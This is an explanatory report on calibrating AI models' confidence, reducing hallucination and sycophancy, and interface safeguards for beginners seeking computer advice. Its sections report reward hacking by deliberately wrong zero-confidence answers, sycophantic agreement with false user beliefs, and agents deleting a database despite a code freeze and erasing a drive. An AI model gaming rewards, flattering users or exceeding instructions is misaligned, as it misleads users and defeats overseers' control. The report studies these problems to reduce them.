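| 75% | 3 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.0 | −3.0 | −1.5 | 0 |

How sure an assistant should be before it answers depends on how much a right answer would help and how much harm a wrong one would do. If the right printer fix saves an hour and a wrong one wastes five minutes, a fix is worth suggesting when it has more than about an 8% chance of working. If someone asks whether they can safely erase a phone, and losing the photos would be 20 times as bad as erasing it would be useful, the assistant should be at least about 95% sure before saying yes. If it is less sure, it should tell the user how to check the backup instead.

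### What happens when a model knows the penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four leading models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions. They also tried to reduce errors by having each model answer every question twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they were inconsistent. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention any penalty. The percentages for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point or so.

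| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, after comparing answers | Wrong, after comparing | No answer, after comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Comparing two answers removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered the share of right answers for every model, so a company that judged the method only by accuracy would reject it.

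The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one earned, all four models scored higher than they had under the same rule without being told it. GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models became more cautious as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still averaged less than zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

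Training can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, using figures from the GPT-5 system card (a company's report on a new model's tests and risks). The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones.

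When Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison, GPT-5-mini was even more cautious. It got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. When they told it that only right answers would earn credit, it answered almost everything and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. That is about ten extra wrong answers for each extra right one, so its usual caution was justified.

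Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee more caution. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% right on a difficult knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, a record at the time. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate covers every question it didn't get right, then out of 100 questions it answered about 39 wrongly and declined to answer about 4. These figures are second-hand, and all the models in this comparison now have successors.

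GPT-5.5 also had the best scores for security and privacy advice in the 2026 test by Kim and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the knowledge test is harder than most everyday security questions. A beginner using such a model would get few wrong answers, but might get little warning when an answer is wrong.

### Rewarding honest numbers

Abstention rules only distinguish answering from not answering. Another approach asks the model to state its confidence and scores that number too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracted a penalty based on its stated confidence, q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong.

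Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average penalty is:

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

If the model states 60%, this is 0.24. It rises to 0.25 if the model states 50%, 0.28 if it states 80% and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. For any chance p of being right, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last part doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so an honest number is always the best choice.

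The reward must also encourage the model to give its best answer. If the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. Since p² rises with p, the model earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other ways of scoring confidence can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one. If the only reward is for accurate confidence, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right loses 0.25 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and found that it can arise in practice. Keeping the point for a right answer doesn't always prevent it. If the penalty were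 twice as large, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn −0.08 points on average, and the deliberately wrong one would still earn 0.

Tan and colleagues also prove that rewards like the one Damani and colleagues used are equivalent to applying the abstention rule at many thresholds at once. If a model took the same test at every threshold from 0% to 100%, answering whenever its stated confidence was above the threshold, the squared-error reward would be a weighted average of its scores, with low thresholds counting most. By changing the weights, a company can penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. In experiments, models' confidence tended to shift in the intended direction. Penalizing overconfidence more could suit advice on erasing a phone, where it is better to be slightly too doubtful.

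Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions about sets of short passages. They removed one of the two passages needed for the answer in a third of the questions, and both in another third. The table compares training with and without the penalty. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

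| | Before this training | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question: right answers | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Same kind: calibration error | 53 points | 37 points | 3 points |
| Same kind: discrimination | 54% | 50% | 69% |
| Six other tests: right answers | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other tests: calibration error | 40 points | 46 points | 21 points |
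| Six other tests: discrimination | 54% | 50% | 68% |

The ordinary reward made the model much more accurate on the questions it trained on, but left its stated confidence useless for spotting mistakes. On the other tests, its calibration was worse than before training. The combined reward improved calibration on every test with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty helped little, cutting the calibration error on the first set of questions from 37 to 34 points.

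An average gap of 21 points on unfamiliar subjects is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. The method also needs questions whose answers a computer can check. A company could collect many such questions about menu settings, but it is harder to write an answer key for whether someone's files are safe.

Good calibration doesn't always protect the user. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was wrong every time would have no calibration error if it always stated 0% confidence. Some people ignore warnings that an answer is low-confidence, so it may be better to withhold such answers.

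### Do the hedges match the model's own confidence?

Assistants usually express doubt in words, so researchers have also tested whether those words match the model's internal confidence. They often estimate that confidence by asking the model the same question many times. If nine out of ten other answers are consistent with the first, the model's estimated confidence in the first answer is about 90%. A hedge is faithful if it matches this estimate, whether or not the answer is true.

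By this standard, assistants hedge poorly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 for faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect match. Even a model that states everything as certain would score 0.5, because the score gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence. Such a model would get full marks where its internal confidence is 100%, none where it is 0%, and half on average.

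A model might use "probably" differently from people but consistently, so users could learn how much confidence the word indicates for that assistant. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it.

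These averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well within one set of questions, with typical errors of 8 to 16 percentage points. Averages from one set predicted confidence in another less well, with errors of 12 to 29 points. The model also used different hedges at similar levels of confidence, so readers could learn little from whether it wrote "possibly" or "probably".

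Most models seemed to rank the hedges in a similar order across sets, partly because sentences with no hedge came at one end. Without those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user who has learned how far to trust "probably" in advice about printer problems may therefore misjudge it in advice about backups.

Models lose some information about their confidence when they put it into words. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The model's probability for its chosen answer was the best calibrated, followed by the consistency of repeated answers, then hedges, then confidence stated as a number. Models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages.

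Terranova and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions made their internal probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the confidence they stated in words or numbers. Beginners see only the stated confidence, so the change could help them overall, although stated confidence was still a less reliable guide than the internal probabilities.

Speakers of different languages also interpret hedges differently. Compared with English speakers, Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence in very doubtful phrases, and Japanese speakers saw less in confident ones. A company that tunes its assistant's hedges on English speakers may get them wrong for speakers of other languages.

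### Training models to hedge faithfully

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to express less confidence in answers they gave inconsistently. They had the model answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times, measured how often the other answers contradicted each answer, and chose a hedge to match, such as "likely" for a confidence of 55% to 70%. Another model rewrote the answers to include these hedges, and the researchers then trained the original model on the rewritten answers, without needing to check which were true.

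For the largest model tested, with 13 billion adjustable numbers, training raised faithfulness from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the model to express its uncertainty, without this training, raised it only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Preparing the data took about 15 hours, and the training then took a few hours on one chip.

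Faithful hedges can still mislead people who ask for computer advice, because a model can be consistently wrong. If it learned from old web pages that people should change their passwords regularly, it may give that advice ten times out of ten. Training it to hedge faithfully would then teach it to call the advice certain. Folk theories that many people repeat online are likely to produce consistent mistakes like this.

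The wording can also confuse people. One trained model answered a question about a film with "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". This accurately reflects the model's low confidence in the name, but it is a strange way to answer. "It is unlikely that your photos are in the cloud" would be worse, because a beginner would think the photos probably weren't there, without realizing that the model had guessed they were and was reporting low confidence in its guess.

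In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) split the problem in two, first training models to give each sentence a number matching their internal confidence. The reward also covered correctness and calibration, which should help against consistent mistakes. During training, the models had to predict how faithful these numbers were to their internal confidence, and a faithful answer counted for more if that prediction was accurate.

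Another model then turned the numbers into hedges suited to the reader and the situation, so the company could change the wording for beginners without repeating the expensive training. The method did better than earlier ones on 10 tasks, and its extra self-prediction step improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred its hedges to those of the strongest earlier method 96% of the time on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. They were judging the writing, and the test didn't show whether the hedges helped anyone decide better.

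Developers can also correct a model's hedges after it answers, without retraining it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewrites finished answers so that their wording matches a separate estimate of confidence. This worked better than instructing models to hedge well. But the hedges can only be as good as the estimate, and the best estimate came from asking the model the same question several times, so every answer takes more computation.

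### Less agreement and less warmth

An assistant with well-calibrated hedges could still drop a correct answer when the user disagrees, so it needs separate training to reduce sycophancy. This is especially important because, in the study by Bo and colleagues, a sycophantic assistant gave novices worse advice, and most of them didn't recognise the advice as sycophantic.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training, according to the GPT-5 system card (2025). The sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and a lower score doesn't prove that the model corrects more false beliefs about computers. In the test by Sathyanathan and colleagues, the smaller GPT-5 Mini still failed to challenge about a third of false claims.

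Companies may also train assistants to be friendlier, which can make them less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to answer more warmly while keeping the content the same. The warmer models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions and agreed with more of the user's false beliefs. The problem was worse when the user sounded sad. Training the models to be colder didn't have the same effect, so the extra mistakes probably came from the warmth rather than the retraining itself.

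Someone who thinks they have lost their family photos is likely to sound upset, and may well prefer a warm answer. The experiment didn't include that situation, and it tested only one way of adding warmth. An assistant can be kind about the loss and still be accurate about whether the files can be recovered, but training for warmth alone doesn't seem to teach that.

### What the companies ask for

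OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec about how its assistants should behave. According to OpenAI, it states that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, summarise its ranking as a correct answer first, then no answer, then a wrong one, and call it vague. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so a model could follow it with any confidence threshold above zero. For example, it could answer whenever it has at least a 10% chance of being right, or only when it has at least a 95% chance.

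Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it matters and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Taken literally, the second requirement is that Claude's stated confidence match its actual confidence. A model that was consistently wrong about password rules, but sure it was right, could meet that requirement while giving bad advice with complete confidence. But under the constitution, Claude's uncertainty should also rest on evidence and sound reasoning, which is closer to calibration.

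These documents describe goals, so they aren't evidence of how the assistants behave. They also leave the model to judge what is at stake for the user. That is probably unavoidable, since beginners rarely say how sure they need the assistant to be and may not know that a step could erase their files.

### Would better training protect beginners?

Nobody has shown that any of these methods reduces harm to beginners who ask about computers. The experiments mostly used factual questions, mathematics and short passages, each with one correct answer. By contrast, advice on a slow laptop may contain ten steps, one of which is dangerous on some machines. The studies of faithful hedging measured only whether a model's wording matched its confidence, so they don't show whether users lost fewer files.

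Better results on these tests could also fail to help users. A better-calibrated assistant will still hedge on some correct answers, and people often follow advice they doubt because they have no other. Declining to answer may protect them more reliably than hedging, since it gives them no false instruction to follow. But they could then turn to a worse source, such as a fake support line in the search results.

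To test this extra training directly, researchers would give two groups of beginners the same computer tasks, one group using an assistant with the training and the other using a version without it. They would count how much right and wrong advice each group followed. They would also need to inspect the computers for open ports, missing backups and other problems the participants couldn't see.

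## Which changes to the interface reduce the harm?

Even a well-trained assistant will sometimes be wrong, so companies also try to limit the harm through the interface (the warnings, links, questions and buttons around the answer). Many of these measures work only if the user does something, such as read a warning or open a link. A few, such as automatic backups, can protect people who never notice the mistake. Researchers have mostly tested measures that rely on the user, and their tests have involved trivia, logic puzzles, meals and shopping rather than computer problems.

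### Warnings and reminders

A line such as "AI can make mistakes" takes almost no time to read, and there is some evidence that warnings can work. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found in *Fakes of Varying Shades* that a warning about possible inaccuracies helped people detect made-up content without significantly lowering their belief in genuine content.

The experiment by Bo and colleagues with law school admission questions and jars of beans gives a better idea of the drawbacks of these changes. It tested highlighting, a reminder to verify the advice, and a version that gave the reasoning but no final answer. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Advice counts as good if it would have improved that answer, and as bad otherwise. For the jars, any move towards the AI's estimate counts as following the advice.

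| How the advice appeared | Reasoning: good advice followed | Reasoning: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the reasoning questions, people who saw the reminder were about 1.6 times as likely to follow good advice as bad advice, compared with 1.2 times for people who saw plain advice. No measure clearly improved this ratio for the jars. The reminder added little time.

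The wording of a reminder may matter. The one in this experiment told people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem, which is more specific than saying that AI makes mistakes. Survey respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked general warnings and preferred phrases such as "double-check for accuracy". Their preference doesn't show that these phrases would make anyone check more. Most of the respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, and according to the paper's guidance, new users may need more reminders.

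A warning can also backfire. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people may take a disclaimer as a sign that the assistant is honest and aware of its limits. Telling a beginner to "double-check" is also of little use if they don't know where to look.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Links let people check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links with 308 US adults, who each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. Fewer than half the people in a pilot had got the questions right. Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. An answer could come with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. People could open the links but not search the web, and nobody told them whether they had answered correctly.

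| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. With links alone, people followed fewer wrong answers than they did with neither links nor explanations, and they didn't reject more right ones. They spent about half a minute longer on each wrong answer.

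Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If people kept following answers at the rates in the table, and following a wrong answer did as much harm as rejecting a right one, links with explanations would do less harm than links alone once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. If following a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, that threshold would rise to about 93%. These thresholds are rough, because people might treat a more accurate assistant differently.

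Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, much like the students who felt no need to open Copilot's citations. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for people who had links but opened none. Those who opened links also spent about twice as long on each question. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't count on elsewhere.

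Many real answers give people no link to open, and a phrase like "according to Microsoft" doesn't help a beginner find the right page. Biswas and Lin found language that invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers they studied, but a written web address in only 1.33%. Some of the apps may have shown links that are missing from the records.

Contradictions within an answer can also make people warier of it. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Since only three questions had contradictions, something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

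Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions in an assistant's answers. According to *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), an earlier study found that such highlighting can reduce overreliance. Highlighting could suit beginners, because they need no technical knowledge to notice that an assistant has called a file both recoverable and lost. But the software would find nothing to highlight in an answer that is wrong but consistent.

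Asking the assistant follow-up questions seems less useful. In a smaller study before the main experiment, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with suggested follow-ups, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same answer.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts people so that they think before accepting advice. Doctors use checklists this way. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the main study of these steps with AI advice. Its 199 participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

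In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs. In the first, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the second, they chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed that the AI was processing the image.

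When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, while people without AI found it 49% of the time. Forcing therefore undid a little under half of the damage from wrong suggestions. It didn't improve overall accuracy, perhaps because people also rejected some good suggestions. The three forcing designs did about equally well, and people found them more complex than the ordinary ones.

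Forcing may also help some people more than others, but the evidence is mixed. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got the whole replacement right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace.

A beginner may not know enough to make use of the pause. Most people know something about food, and about half the participants could find the right ingredient unaided. Someone who has never heard of a router port can't usefully guess whether to open one before seeing the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. It also describes an experiment in which 373 participants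 judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

Leaving out the final answer is another way to make people think. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, it led people to ignore more bad advice in both tasks. But in the jar task they also ignored much more of the good advice, and the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the original question nearly doubled. Leaving out the answer would also be a poor way to give computer instructions, since a beginner who has to work out the last command may get it wrong.

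### Questions before the answer

An assistant can also ask for information before it answers. The right step often depends on facts that beginners leave out. "How do I free up space?" has different answers for an iPhone and a Windows laptop, and the menus can change with the version. The NYU researchers also propose that the assistant consider who controls the device, account, network or data.

Asking people questions before answering them can prevent wrong answers, but it may also make people check less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as renting a flat or planning a trip. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away. Everyone saw one reply that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them.

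| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct replies unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed replies unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant didn't differ. They were least careful about the topics it had asked about, accepting 60% of replies with a mistake on one of those topics, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. For example, someone might say they want to install a smart lock themselves. The assistant then recommends one they can install, but it takes two weeks to arrive and they need it within one.

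An assistant might ask which version of Windows someone has, then give steps that are correct for that version but wrong for their type of account. A user who has just answered that question may assume the assistant has considered everything else too.

The experiment could not show whether such questions reduce wrong answers, which is their main benefit, because the researchers made the same share of replies wrong in both groups. When people accept 52% of wrong answers instead of 39%, the assistant has to make a quarter fewer mistakes to keep the number of accepted wrong answers the same. If questions cut wrong answers from 20 in 100 to 15, people would still accept about 8. If questions cut them to 5, people would accept fewer than 3. A question about the device could easily bring a large improvement, but the researchers did not measure this.

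Participants could find every mistake by comparing the reply with a list of requirements on the same screen. Beginners with computer problems rarely have such a list. In a pilot with 21 people, 6 noticed a broken requirement and only 1 noticed a factual error that contradicted the sources provided.

Zheng and colleagues suggest showing users which requirements the assistant has checked and which parts of the answer rest on assumptions. For computer advice, an answer could begin with "These steps are for Windows 11 on a laptop you own", so the user can notice if any of that is wrong. The assistant should also explain how to check the Windows version, since a beginner may otherwise guess.

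### Teaching people how the system works

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends correcting people's misconceptions about language models by teaching them how the models work and where they fail, in a way that suits what they already know. This takes more of a beginner's time than reading a warning, but they could apply what they learn to other products.

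There is some evidence that training changes how people use assistants. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model for a science task, at least in the short term. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports that after users were trained in AI literacy and prompt writing, the assistant copied their mistaken rankings into its advice less often. But users' mistakes still influenced the advice, which made both the advice and the users' final results worse.

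Neither study taught people about backups, encryption or browsers. The evidence on short explanations of those subjects is discouraging, since the text browsers show in a private window failed to correct people's misconceptions about private browsing. An assistant can explain the relevant point at the moment it matters, for example that a synced folder is not a backup because deleting a file in one place deletes it everywhere. That explanation takes a few seconds to read and addresses a belief that could lead the user to lose files. No one has tested whether people would believe it or remember it a month later.

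### Protection when nobody spots the mistake

Some measures don't require the user to judge whether the advice is right. None of the experiments in this section tested them with beginners, so the argument for them is based mostly on how they work and on a few incidents.

| Measure | What it does | What it asks of the user | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | The assistant answers from the maker's own help page | To give the product and version | The page covers another version, or the assistant adds a step of its own |
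| Preview | Shows what a step will change | To read it | The user approves a long list unread |
| Backup before a change | Copies the files somewhere else first | Time and storage space | The copy is incomplete, or the same command deletes it |
| Undo | Restores the earlier state | To notice the problem in time | The time limit passes |
| Confirmation | Stops before a destructive step | To understand the consequence | The user clicks "Yes" out of habit |
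| Limited access | Keeps an agent away from important data | Nothing, if it is on by default | The agent needs that data for the task |

The NYU researchers recommend that assistants prefer the maker's documentation, government guidance and academic research to forums, marketing and pages written to rank well in search results. The source should also match the user's product and version. To do this, an assistant would identify the product, find the current page, answer only from that page and show the passage it used. If no page fits, it should say so instead of guessing. This would help prevent mistakes about menu names that have changed and features such as Replit's rollback. But users can't learn from a help page whether their own photos have finished uploading.

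A preview might have stopped Google's agent from erasing the photographer's D drive, because a list of everything on the drive would have looked wrong even to a beginner. But people don't always examine what they approve. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, and three of the five tasks contained planted errors.

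Before judging the work, one group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than the group that considered changes, but no group clearly did better than the control group. A further analysis that allowed for differences between participants linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, although the group that answered only those questions accepted flawed work most often. Showing people a plan and asking them questions about it is therefore not a proven safeguard.

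Backups and undo need less attention from the user. Rollback restored Jason Lemkin's database at Replit, and Dropbox restored William Baude's lecture notes, even though nobody had stopped either deletion. Both men noticed the loss soon afterwards. Undo is less useful for damage that stays hidden, and it can't take back a password given to a scammer.

Controls outside the agent are necessary because an agent may not follow instructions, as when Replit's agent violated Lemkin's code freeze. For example, keeping the development and live databases separate protects the live data even if the agent does not follow an instruction and the user misses a bad command.

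Confirmation prompts work best when they are rare and specific. A beginner can't tell from "Are you sure?" what they would lose, but they can from "This will delete 4,000 photos from your laptop and your online storage."

A chatbot that can only write text can't make a backup or block a command, but it can recommend steps the device can undo before any others.

### Freeing up disk space

Suppose someone writes, "My laptop is full. How do I free up space?" The laptop runs Windows, and the photos are in a folder that syncs with OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. An assistant might give a bare instruction (all the replies here are invented):

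> Your photos are already in OneDrive, so you can delete them from your laptop. Then empty the Recycle Bin.

OneDrive keeps the folder and the online storage matching, so deleting the photos from the laptop normally deletes them online too. Emptying the Recycle Bin then removes the easiest way to get them back. The advice still sounds reasonable to anyone who thinks of OneDrive as a second copy. The user would see plenty of free space and might not miss the photos for months.

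Before giving any steps, the assistant could ask one question:

> Is this your own laptop and OneDrive account, or does your work or school manage them?

If an employer manages the account, the user could lose access to the photos when they leave the job. If the laptop and account are the user's own, the assistant could continue:

> I wouldn't delete the photos from your laptop, because that would normally delete them from OneDrive as well. I can't see whether they've all finished uploading, but you can spot-check by signing in to OneDrive on your phone and opening some of the newest and oldest ones. If any are missing, I wouldn't go any further.
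>
> If they all open, you can right-click one photo on your laptop and choose "Free up space", which removes the laptop's copy but keeps the one online. If the photo downloads when you open it again, you can do the same with the rest of the folder. To put the photos back on your laptop later, you can right-click the folder and choose "Always keep on this device".

As in the phone reset example, the assistant hedges only about the upload, which the user can check. Trying one photo first limits the loss if the assistant is wrong about the menu option. Undoing the change requires an internet connection and enough free space on the laptop. Opening a few photos doesn't prove that every photo is safe, so anyone with irreplaceable pictures should copy them to an external drive first. The laptop's disk is too full to hold a backup.

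This version takes several minutes longer, and some people will skip the check. An agent with access to the laptop could list the photos that haven't uploaded and leave them alone, free up one file as a test, and show how much space the rest would save. The software running the agent could also block permanent deletion during the task, so that the user wouldn't lose their photos because of a misunderstanding about OneDrive.
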